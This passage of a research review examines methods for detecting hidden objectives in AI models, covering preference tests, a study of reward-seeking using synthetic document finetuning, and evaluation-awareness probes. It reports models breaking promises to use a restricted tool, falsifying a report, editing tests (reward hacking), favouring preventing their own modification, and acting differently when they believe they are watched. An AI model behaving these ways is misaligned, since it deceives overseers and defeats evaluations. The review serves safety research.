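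Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, likewise found that preferences about flights, restaurants and products stayed largely stable in nine open-weight models when they changed the wording or the order of the options. The preferences varied more between models than between versions of the same question.

Trhlik and colleagues also had the models choose between 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving animals or preventing deaths, and inferred from the choices how much each outcome was worth to the model. The broad order barely changed between tasks (the average rank correlation was 0.96). But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically differed by a factor of 2.47 between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing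 a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none for the other tasks.

The model's choices could suggest a hidden objective of self-preservation when it writes essays, but not when it writes news articles. This difference counts against such an objective, which should affect both if it governed the model's choices generally. It doesn't rule one out, because the model may have been choosing what suited the essay rather than what it favoured. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects.

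These choices also had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could do either a set number of items or twice as many. With the amount of text held equal, the models tended to pick the shorter version more often for tedious jobs, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. In an experiment with questions to answer, six of the 20 models favoured the first or second slot so strongly that they would choose it at least 76% of the time if the options were equally attractive. The researchers corrected for this statistically when they ranked the options.

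Avoiding tedium looks like an objective, and Wang and colleagues argue that developers have no reason to train for it. But the experiment did not vary the consequences of the choice. Suppose the model had learned that picking the short list led to the long job. If it was avoiding tedious work, it should pick the long list, whereas if it just tended to choose short lists of dull items, it would still pick the short one.

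### Will a model give something up?

Two recent studies tried cost tests. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms full of letters to read and answer. One room held letters on topics the model had said it liked. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism. The rooms changed places between sessions, so a model had to go to a different place to find the same letters. In the ten sessions without prices, Claude Sonnet 4 started with its preferred topics every time, and Claude Opus 4 did so nine times. This is a small-scale example of the second kind of consistency.

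Entry then cost 20 coins for the preferred room and 2 for the room with the criticism. Opus 4 still read an average of 6.0 letters in the preferred room and 4.0 in the criticism room. Sonnet 4's clear preference nearly disappeared (3.8 letters against 3.6). When the rooms paid coins instead, with the largest payment for the criticism, Sonnet 4 read more letters there than in the room it had preferred. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had shown no real preference before, also read more letters in the criticism room than in that one.

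It is doubtful that the price was a real cost to the models, because Tagliabue and Dung concede that they never gave the coins a purpose. Each model also started with 200 coins and could read several letters after paying once, so reading six letters in the preferred room could cost as little as a tenth of its coins. The averages are also rough, since each condition had only ten sessions.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used a simpler game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but picking 3 also brings a threatened consequence, such as shutdown or less computing power, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 brings free time. The choice varied significantly with the intensity in 23 of 48 combinations of model and consequence. A stricter classification, which also considered the size and shape of the effect, found coherent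 trade-offs in only 5 combinations and none at all in 26. But the prompt told the model that its goal was to maximise its points, so a model that ignored the threats may simply have been following instructions. The game was also made up, so the model's choice had no real consequences for it.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) makes the most serious criticism of preference studies. Zhou and Ackerman first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities. The choices were highly coherent, since a single ranking per model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Next they asked each model to write a competition entry, which was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high in half the cases and low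 in the other half.

Judges who didn't know which pieces were which preferred those written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better. When simply told to make an effort, they wrote pieces that won 76.8% of comparisons. This ability check, of the kind Everitt and colleagues recommend, makes the null result much more convincing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking need not motivate a model's behavior outside the choice task that revealed it.

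The models may not have believed in the sponsor. The same set-up did affect their work when the sponsor would fund something harmful, as those pieces won only 40.5% of comparisons with pieces that had no stated consequence. But that could be because developers train models to avoid helping with harm, which could affect their work even if they didn't believe the money was real. So the experiment doesn't fully rule out preferences that would matter if the model took the stakes seriously.

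If the coding agent prefers A only when it picks a library, that isn't enough to show that it aims to help V, because the preference could just be a habit in how it picks libraries. An objective of helping V should also affect other decisions that matter to V, such as how carefully the agent fixes a fault in a program that already uses V's service.

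## Does the choice follow the model's beliefs about what is rewarded?

Since a reward-seeking agent would switch from library A to B on learning that graders prefer B, a tester can run a swap test on the grader's approval by changing only what the model believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming in AI models, does this with three choices of Python style:

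- building a list with a *list comprehension*, a compact one-line expression, or with a loop that adds the items one by one
- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- handling errors defensively, by catching them and carrying on with a fallback value, or "failing fast", by stopping the program at once

Python treats single and double quotation marks identically, and a comprehension and a loop can produce the same list. The choice about errors is less neutral, because it changes how the program behaves when something goes wrong. Still, a model has no obvious reason to think that graders care about any of these choices more than users do. If its style changes with its beliefs about graders, those beliefs are probably causing the change.

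### Why not simply tell the model what the grader wants?

Putting the belief in the prompt would be much easier, and the researchers tried this first. In a note added to short Python questions, they told the model that the grader rewards one style and that another *authority* prefers the opposite. An authority is any party whose preferences might govern the model's choices, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. Then they swapped the two preferences. When they also ordered a model to please one authority at all costs, its style followed that authority, so the test can at least detect a planted preference.

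Without such orders, the results were erratic. When the note was in the user's message, GPT-5.5 sided with the grader by 19 percentage points in one comparison and 40 in another. After the researchers added a line to the start of the message labelling the task "subtle_bug", GPT-5.5 sided against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

This is likely because a capable model detects the conflict in the prompt and tries to infer what the tester is looking for. In one transcript, GPT-5.5's reasoning considered whether the grader's stated preference was a trap. A reward-seeking model might believe that the real grader, the one scoring the test, rewards loyalty to users. It would then side with the user and give the same answer as a model that cares about users.

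A model may also not believe the note. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave false facts to a small model, Qwen3-8B. When it went along with them, it almost always named the prompt as its source. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had more success with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Persuasive prompts led it to use false facts in its work, but it often gave them up when another model argued against them.

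The prompt test also failed to consistently rank *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training, from the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. An early and a late checkpoint both favoured the grader, but which one favoured it more depended on where the note appeared in the prompt. Of five other prompt-based tests, two scored the early checkpoint higher, two scored the late one higher, and one scored them equally.

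The researchers call this a failure because they expected reward-seeking to grow during training. That reason for rejecting a measurement is somewhat circular, and they acknowledge that most of these signals could look the same whether or not the expectation is right. Two other findings strengthen their case. The late checkpoint reasoned more often about being evaluated. It was also worse at following instructions of any kind, so it might respond less to a note about graders even if it had become more reward-seeking.

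### Changing what the model believes

The alternative is *synthetic document finetuning*. Researchers use a language model to write thousands of articles, textbook passages and memos that treat an invented claim as true, then finetune the model under study on them. The claim no longer has to appear in the test prompt, so the prompt contains no stated conflict that the model could recognise as a test.

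Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. One invented fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A model that believes this should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for the extra wear when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. Models finetuned on documents generally did use their new beliefs in these indirect ways. They also mostly kept these beliefs when told they had just been finetuned on something false, or when a second model argued with them over several turns.

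Beliefs in blatant falsehoods were less robust. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. A claim about which quotation marks a grader favours should be easier to believe, since it contradicts little that the model has learned.

For the study of reward-seeking, the researchers wrote about 4,600 documents (roughly 10 million tokens) for each belief. The documents describe what an authority rewards but never how AI models respond. If they had described responses, the model could have copied them, and the result would have been a new habit instead of a response to a belief.

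### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose a model learns from such documents that graders reward comprehensions and starts to write more of them. It may be seeking reward. It may also be trying to help users, having inferred that they like comprehensions too, since graders presumably reward good code. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. Or reading so much about comprehensions may simply have primed the model to write them.

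The researchers' first attempts failed because of belief transfer. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents about a fictional European Union regulation that required comprehensions. The model wrote comprehensions even though it hadn't been trained to please the EU, because it reasoned that OpenAI's leadership would want to comply with EU law. Models trained to please other authorities behaved similarly. Their style shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not show which authority a model had been trained to please.

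The solution was to give the grader an opponent. The researchers finetune two copies of the same model. One learns that the grader G prefers a feature f, such as comprehensions, while a rival authority D prefers the opposite, ¬f. The other copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy's programs show the feature, the *log-odds gap* is

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f),

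where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with the rival.

The logarithm of the odds is useful because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move. A rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, as does a rise from 50% to about 92%, so the two count as equal changes. The researchers also smooth the rates by counting k cases out of n as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which avoids infinite values when a feature appears in none or all of the programs.

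A simplified model shows what the subtraction removes. Let b be the strength of the model's habit of using f, w_G and w_D the pull of the two authorities, and s how much the model draws on the documents while working. If the log-odds of f are b + s(w_G − w_D) in one copy and b − s(w_G − w_D) in the other, then

Δ = 2s(w_G − w_D).

The habit b cancels out. Any general effect of reading about f also cancels out, because both copies read equally long sets of documents for and against it.

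Belief transfer is harder to remove completely. If the rival is the user, the documents state what users want, so a model that remembers this needn't infer it from the grader's preference. But if the rival is EU law, a model that cares only about users might still reason that a grader is a better guide to their taste than a regulation. Comparing the grader with users is therefore the most informative for this purpose, although the "users" here are the worldwide community of people who program with AI, whose tastes the person making the request may not share.

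### The gap in the honesty test

The same method works for choices that aren't neutral. In the test with the restricted tool, f is breaking the promise not to use the tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Without smoothing, the gap is

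log(0.87/0.13) − log(0.09/0.91) ≈ 1.90 + 2.31 ≈ 4.2.

For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, which gives

log(0.40/0.60) − log(0.24/0.76) ≈ −0.405 + 1.153 ≈ 0.75.

So the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint, but only by about 2 in the early one.

In the 87% condition, the model had also learned that its developers' leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. In one transcript, the model recalled this but reasoned that keeping its word would make the program fail the grader's tests, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway. The researchers hand-picked this transcript, but they report that the late checkpoint's reasoning often makes the choice explicit. A second test, in which the model has to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, also showed a small gap in the early checkpoint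 and a large one in the late checkpoint.

The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. In the early checkpoint, promise-breaking fell well below its original level under both beliefs, probably because all the documents discussed honesty at length. In the late checkpoint, it stayed near its original level when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and collapsed when they described one that rewards honesty. One would expect this if the late checkpoint had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

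### Does the method find preferences that are known to exist?

Nobody knows in advance which authority o3 favours, so the researchers first tried the method on models they had given known preferences. They made three *model organisms* from gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in the maze experiments: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

To make each model, they instructed the original model to act on behalf of that model's authority in office tasks where the three authorities wanted different things. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote the reasoning to present pleasing that authority as the model's own aim, and finetuned the original model on the edited runs. None of these tasks involved the three Python style choices.

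On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. When the grader was set against users, for example, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method was right about the models that pleased the grader and the leadership, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on all three sets.

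The researchers attribute this more to that model than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had worked less well than the other two kinds. On all four sets of tasks, the training did move the gap towards users, but not always far enough to change its sign. The method thus detected the direction of the change correctly, which suggests that comparing two versions of a model is more trustworthy than relying on a single gap. For instance, if the documents about graders are slightly more convincing than those about users, every gap will be too high, but the bias should largely cancel when comparing a model before and after training.

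Two other models provided a check that the researchers had not designed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both learned to cheat by editing the tests, a form of specification gaming that AI researchers call *reward hacking*. A model that does this is not necessarily reward-seeking, because it could have learned a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader.

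The gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three rival authorities, rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training had a deeper effect on gpt-oss-120b. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow cheating habit would not explain why these models changed how they built lists to suit the grader. Their training had apparently made them more responsive to graders in general.

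Chance differences between finetuning runs seem too small to explain such results. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the final rates all lay between 82% and 86%. This range probably understates the variation, because any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents. The experiment also used an earlier version of the recipe.

### The trend during o3's training

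The researchers then measured four checkpoints of o3, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run aimed at improving its abilities. They used four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), which form six pairs. Combining these pairs with three style features and two opposite sets of beliefs required 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all.

Each copy worked through 14 coding evaluations, four of them from the earlier tests. In the other ten, the model faced a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, and had to write some Python in its response. For this measurement, the researchers looked only at the style of the code, not at how the model resolved the dilemma.

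Averaged over all 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew against each of the three rivals, while gaps between the other authorities changed much less. For each rival, the researchers estimated the probability that the gap was larger at the end of training than at the start as 1.000, to three decimal places. These probabilities account for chance variation in the models' answers but not for variation between training runs, and there was only one run.

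The rise varied by evaluation. It was clear on the short Python tasks and in the broken-promise test, where the probability of a rise was at least 0.99 against every rival. On ordinary programming exercises that the model solved as an agent, the probability was between 0.60 and 0.81. On ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank, as the probability that it had grown was 0.17. Across the ten added evaluations, the probability exceeded 0.95 in 20 of the 30 comparisons.

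In a forum post about *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the researchers argue that the trend must be specific to the grader. If later checkpoints had merely become more inclined to follow whatever authority the documents described, they say, the gaps between the other authorities would have grown too. The formula Δ = 2s(w_G − w_D) shows a weakness in this argument. If two authorities influence the model about equally, the gap between them stays near zero however large s becomes. So a model that leaned towards the grader from the start, and later simply made more use of the documents, would also show growing gaps for the grader and flat gaps between the other authorities.

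Later checkpoints did use the documents more. Among the answers with the longest reasoning in the ten added evaluations, the share that mentioned an implanted preference rose from about 1% to 11%. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The grader's gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. This result is the best reply to the objection, but it relies on few answers, because the filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers in any of those evaluations.

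The evidence gave less support to other explanations. The trend persisted when the researchers compared answers with reasoning of similar length and when they used plain percentages instead of log-odds. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the difference was about the same for all four authorities. One untested explanation is that a model that is better at programming might associate coding style with graders more readily than with users or executives. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide.

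### When the model remembers only the grader

The contrast works as intended only if the model considers both preferences, and mostly it doesn't. When the o3 checkpoints mentioned an implanted preference while working, it was almost always the grader's. They hardly ever mentioned the preferences attributed to users, the leadership or EU law, although they could usually state these correctly when asked directly.

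Belief transfer is then a possible explanation again. A model that recalls only that graders reward single quotes might conclude that single quotes are good style and use them for the user's sake. It would not be overriding the user's preference, because it never recalled that preference. The broken-promise transcript, in which the model weighed both sides and chose the grader's, is therefore stronger evidence than a change of quotation marks by a model that considered only the grader's side.

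The researchers see the lopsided recall as a sign of what they are measuring, since a model that cares about an authority will think about it more. Their model organisms provide some support. They finetuned the one that pleased OpenAI's leadership on documents in which EU law prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops. It then answered correctly about EU law only 27% of the time. When the researchers looked more closely at this case, 18% of the model's answers recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's in order to please it. When they repeated the finetuning with only the documents about EU law, the model answered correctly every time. So it could learn the fact, but its competing loyalty to the leadership interfered. This makes it plausible that o3's failure to mention users also reflects its priorities, though it doesn't show that a checkpoint that forgot the user's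 preference would have ignored it if reminded.

Low recall is a common problem with this technique. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes models that answer questions about a new belief perfectly but then fail to use it on a task. Slocum and colleagues had mixed ordinary web text into the training and started each document with a special marker, so that models would not bring up the invented fact everywhere. For the study of reward-seeking, the researchers removed both safeguards because they wanted the belief to come up. Writing documents that resembled the test tasks helped. One side effect of this kind of training is that between 2% and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's answers trailed off into gibberish, which the study discards.

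### How far the results reach

None of the o3 checkpoints had received safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. One reader of the forum post expected safety training to make a model give more weight to the developer's wishes, but pointed out that the original gpt-oss-120b had received it and still tended to side with the grader. Safety training also often involves graders, so it could conceivably teach a model to pay more attention to them.

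The researchers also treat reward-seeking as specific to a kind of task, not as a general property of the model. Their tasks were mostly short programming problems, where automatic tests are common in training and a habit of thinking about graders would have helped. The same model might ignore graders in casual conversation. It might or might not consider them on long projects, where it may also find the implanted beliefs harder to recall.

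A large gap does not show why the model wants the grader's approval. It might want approval for its own sake, or because a low score could lead developers to modify it in a way that stops it from achieving something else. The researchers' definition deliberately covers both, since both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards while it is watching. The two would behave differently if the grader lost its power, because a model that used approval only to protect another objective would no longer have a reason to please the grader. This experiment never removes the grader's influence. The distinction matters for predicting what such a model would do next, since Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

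The method may stop working as models become more capable. In about 80,000 answers, the researchers found only one in which a model suspected that the implanted information might be a decoy, but they could only detect doubts that the model put into words. One of them wrote in the forum discussion that more capable models might see through fake documents. The method also requires a new finetuning run for each belief. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to believe whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. With 10,000 training facts, the model acted on new ones in 86% of simple questions, up from 9%, but it gave them up more easily when challenged than models finetuned on one fact at a time.

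### What a gap, or its absence, means for a habit

A large gap shows that the model will change its style for the grader, but not that it chose its earlier style for that reason. Someone who puts two spaces after every full stop out of habit may still drop them at once when a journal's rules forbid it. Likewise, a model could write comprehensions because they were common in its training text, then switch to loops on learning that graders reward loops. Showing that it originally chose comprehensions for the grader would require evidence that it already believed graders liked them, and that it stopped preferring them when it lost that belief. The researchers chose neutral features partly because models have little reason to hold such beliefs about them.

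If a consistent choice is only a habit, unaffected by what graders want, the gap should be zero. But the formula Δ = 2s(w_G − w_D) also gives zero in two other cases. First, the two authorities may influence the model equally, as they would if it cared equally about graders and users. Using a rival authority with little influence of its own, such as the fictional EU regulation, helps rule this out. Second, s may be zero because the model never thinks of the documents while it works.

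The second case arises easily, as it did with Kimi K2.5. In the broken-promise test, the model almost never wrote defensive error handling, whichever authority was supposed to want it. Only about 1% of its reasoning in those runs mentioned the implanted preferences, so the runs barely tested whether it would act on them, even though the result looks like a stubborn habit. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on an unfamiliar model could simply mean that the recipe doesn't suit it.

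A null result is more informative if the model recalls both preferences while it works and can write good code in either style when told to, and if a copy of it trained to please the grader responds to the same documents. If the gap is still close to zero, the choice is probably not an attempt to please the grader on that kind of task. For the coding agent, this would be evidence against the grader-belief explanation of why it consistently chooses library A. It could still be choosing A to win customers for vendor V, because documents about graders don't change what V gains when the agent uses A.

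## Does the choice change when the model believes it is observed?

An agent that imports library A to win customers for vendor V may have a reason to hide this, whereas an agent that imports A out of habit has nothing to hide. This *argument from concealment* suggests comparing what a model does when it believes it is being watched with what it does when it believes it is not. A model with a hidden objective may import A less often when it believes it is being watched, but a habit should stay the same.

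The comparison can fail for either clerk. The first clerk may also stop humming when a manager is present, because people are more formal around managers. And if the office gives its stamps away, the second clerk has no reason to stop taking them.

The argument has some support for behaviour that developers forbid. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour becomes more common when researchers remove a model's awareness of being evaluated, and less common when they add it. The effect isn't universal, since Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing thoughts about being evaluated had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Importing a library is also very different from covert harm.

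### When is there something to hide?

Suppose the agent's objective is to get V used. Let g be what importing A is worth to that objective, p the probability the agent gives to someone watching, and L the loss it expects if a watcher sees the choice and objects. The agent picks A if

g > pL.

Observation therefore changes the choice only if it moves p across the threshold g/L.

For a library, L is close to zero. The program works, and the customer can see the import line in the code they receive. An agent with this objective would import A however closely anyone watched, because switching to B would lose V a customer and gain the agent nothing. If the agent had anything to hide, it would be its reason for choosing A, and it can hide that without changing the choice. So a choice that stays the same under observation is hardly any evidence against a hidden objective.

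The test can also miss the objective if L is too large. If L is 100 times g, the agent picks A only when p is below 1%, so a tester who lowers p from 90% to 20% will see B both times. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the opportunity to sabotage AI safety research and found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might do it only when highly confident that nobody would catch it. This is less of a concern for an agent that has already imported A in five hundred programs that anyone could read.

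A habit can also vary with observation, because tests differ from ordinary use in other ways. Suppose that 90% of the table programs in published exercises import A, but only 50% of those in business code do. A model that learned both frequencies will import A more often in a test that resembles an exercise, even if it represents nothing about who is watching. Many tests have a recognisable format. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its reasoning relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

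### A coding style that depends on being tested

A model organism shows how misleading such a difference can be. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model with 49 billion weights to write Python *type hints* in evaluations but not in deployment (ordinary use by customers). Type hints are notes in the code that show what kind of value something is, such as a whole number for an age. Python ignores them when it runs the program, so they are largely a matter of style.

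The training used synthetic documents, followed by finetuning on examples. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* (Kroiz, Kocher and Hua) lists two more traits that this training instilled. The model uses emojis with real users but not with evaluators, and it treats every interaction with "Wood Labs", a fictional evaluation company, as an evaluation, whatever else the prompt contains.

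The clearest figures come from a simpler version of the model organism, which was trained only on documents that describe evaluators as preferring professional formatting, including type hints, and users as preferring minimal code. It was told explicitly in the prompts whether it was in an evaluation or in deployment.

| Model | Type hints when told "evaluation" | Type hints when told "deployment" |
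|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11–12% | 11–12% |
| Simple organism, with reasoning | about 70% | 12% |
| Simple organism, told not to reason | about 25% | about 11% |

Nobody trained a hidden purpose into the model in the second row, and the model isn't hiding anything, since it shows the type hints to the people it believes are evaluating it. Applying the argument from concealment to that row would lead to the false conclusion that the model has a hidden purpose.

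These figures don't quite prove that a habit can depend on observation. The simple organism may be trying to give its readers what they like, because the documents described what evaluators and users like, and that would be an objective, though not a sinister one.

A newer model organism largely removes this doubt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the section sign (§) in its answers whenever it recognises an evaluation. They wrote 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose "X100" models do this. They then finetuned the model further to keep the sign in its answers but stop mentioning evaluations or the sign in its reasoning.

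The researchers tested the organism on standard collections of prompts. In each condition below, the opening instruction identified the organism as an X100 model. In three of them, the instruction also described the situation.

| Prompts | § with nothing added | § when told "evaluation" | § when told "deployment" | § when told "not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
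| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

On the same exam questions, the model's rate of using the § sign ranged from 0.1% to 99.9% depending on what the prompt said about evaluation. The sign does nothing for the model, its developers or the user, so a choice with no apparent purpose can depend almost completely on whether the model believes it is observed. The model also rarely mentions evaluation in its reasoning because the researchers trained it not to, so a model's silence about a test doesn't prove that its choice has a purpose either.

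Both model organisms show only that the dependence is possible. Their makers trained it in deliberately, so neither shows how often ordinary training produces a habit like this by accident.

### Did the model notice the test?

An observation test is informative only if it changes the model's belief about being observed. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. They measure it by asking the model, reading its reasoning or probing its activations.

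Souly and colleagues tested in two ways whether the model could recognize an evaluation. In one, the model saw two transcripts and had to pick the one more likely to come from an evaluation. In the other, they loaded a single transcript into the model's context, as if the model had just taken part in it, and asked whether it was an evaluation. The real transcripts came from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code, a coding agent.

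They also separated two possible signs of a test, an unrealistic environment and an unusual task. To test the effect of the environment alone, they summarised the Institute's real coding tasks and reran them in a simulated environment, with another model playing the user and the tools. The best model picked out the simulated transcript only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But when the task gave the models a chance to sabotage safety research, they recognised the simulation much more easily, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario was. This is encouraging for research on habits, because a request for sales totals is a plausible task.

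But asking a model whether it was being tested raises that possibility, so the answer doesn't show whether the model had thought of it while working. Reading the reasoning avoids this problem but misses anything the model leaves out. The two methods can show opposite trends. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who only read the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being evaluated.

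The type-hint organism shows that a model's behaviour can depend on recognising an evaluation even when it never mentions one. Kroiz and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning and found that it still used more type hints when the prompt suggested an evaluation. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, left the reasoning on but regenerated parts of it until no detectable mention of evaluation remained. The gap in type hints between evaluation and deployment was still 7.0 percentage points in the Nemotron organism and 65.3 points in a smaller one built from Qwen3.5.

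The remaining method is to look in the activations for signs that the model recognizes a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that linear probes, simple classifiers of the kind used in the maze experiments, could tell real test prompts from real deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) checked whether such a probe agrees with what models write. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, and used the average difference in activations as the probe's direction. They then applied the probe to WildChat conversations and to questions from MASK, a test of honesty.

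In all six models studied, the probe distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. Yet the models hardly ever wrote that they might be in a test. A judge model scored at least 93.9% of each model's answers zero for stated awareness. Across prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's was at most 0.19 in absolute value.

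This correlation is low partly because so many answers scored zero. If a share q of the answers gets a nonzero score, and all those scores are equal, the highest possible rank correlation is √(3q(1 − q)). Qwen3-32B, which had the correlation of nearly 0.19, got nonzero scores on 5.27% of its answers, so even a perfect probe could have reached only about 0.39. The agreement was still weak, because random directions in the same model's activations reached 0.134. In four of the six models, the probe did no better than random directions.

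The § organism allows a stricter check, because the sign labels each individual answer. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the sign from the model's activations in the same run, before the model had written it. They tested three methods across four collections of prompts and reported the median AUROC for the best variant of each. Probes reached 0.661, a method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.717, and a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. On one of the collections, all three were close to chance.

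A probe built from the 16 pairs Heidari and colleagues used had a median of only 0.485. So a probe can distinguish conversations from test questions without detecting whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. WildChat and MASK also differ in subject and wording, and a probe could be detecting some of those differences.

Montoya and colleagues had better results with the type-hint organisms. Probes trained on examples without code remained predictive on coding tasks, even where the reasoning no longer mentioned evaluation (AUROC 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5). Their task may have been easier, because their prompts were either evaluation-like or deployment-like, whereas Donnelly and colleagues had to predict which prompts within a single collection the model would treat as a test.

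None of these measures is reliable enough to use alone. If the model's answers to direct questions, its reasoning and a probe's readings all shift when the prompt changes, its belief about being observed has probably changed. If the measures disagree, nobody can yet say which is right.

### Making a test look like real use

A tester can try to avoid making a model suspect a test, instead of measuring its suspicion. In *simulated deployment*, researchers take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove identifying details, delete the older model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. The requests are real and contain the typing errors and half-finished thoughts that invented prompts tend to lack.

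Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, compared such conversations with real traffic and conventional tests. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in all three. They measured awareness in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as real use or an evaluation. One monitor searched the reasoning behind the replies for statements that this was a test of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Another searched for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about the oversight process.

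| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84–76.0% |

The 5.4% for real conversations is not zero partly because some users really do test the model informally, and others bring it their homework.

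These figures show that GPT-5.2 could not tell simulated use from real use by the methods tried, but they don't show that it believed nobody was watching. A model can believe a conversation is real and still expect the developer to monitor it. The argument from concealment depends on whether the model expects to be monitored, not on whether the conversation is a test.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and connect to services whose state keeps changing. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to a copy of the project's files and a record of earlier tool calls. They asked a GPT-5.4-based judge to pick the real run from a pair. The judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the files and record, the judge chose the simulated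 run 11.6% of the time.

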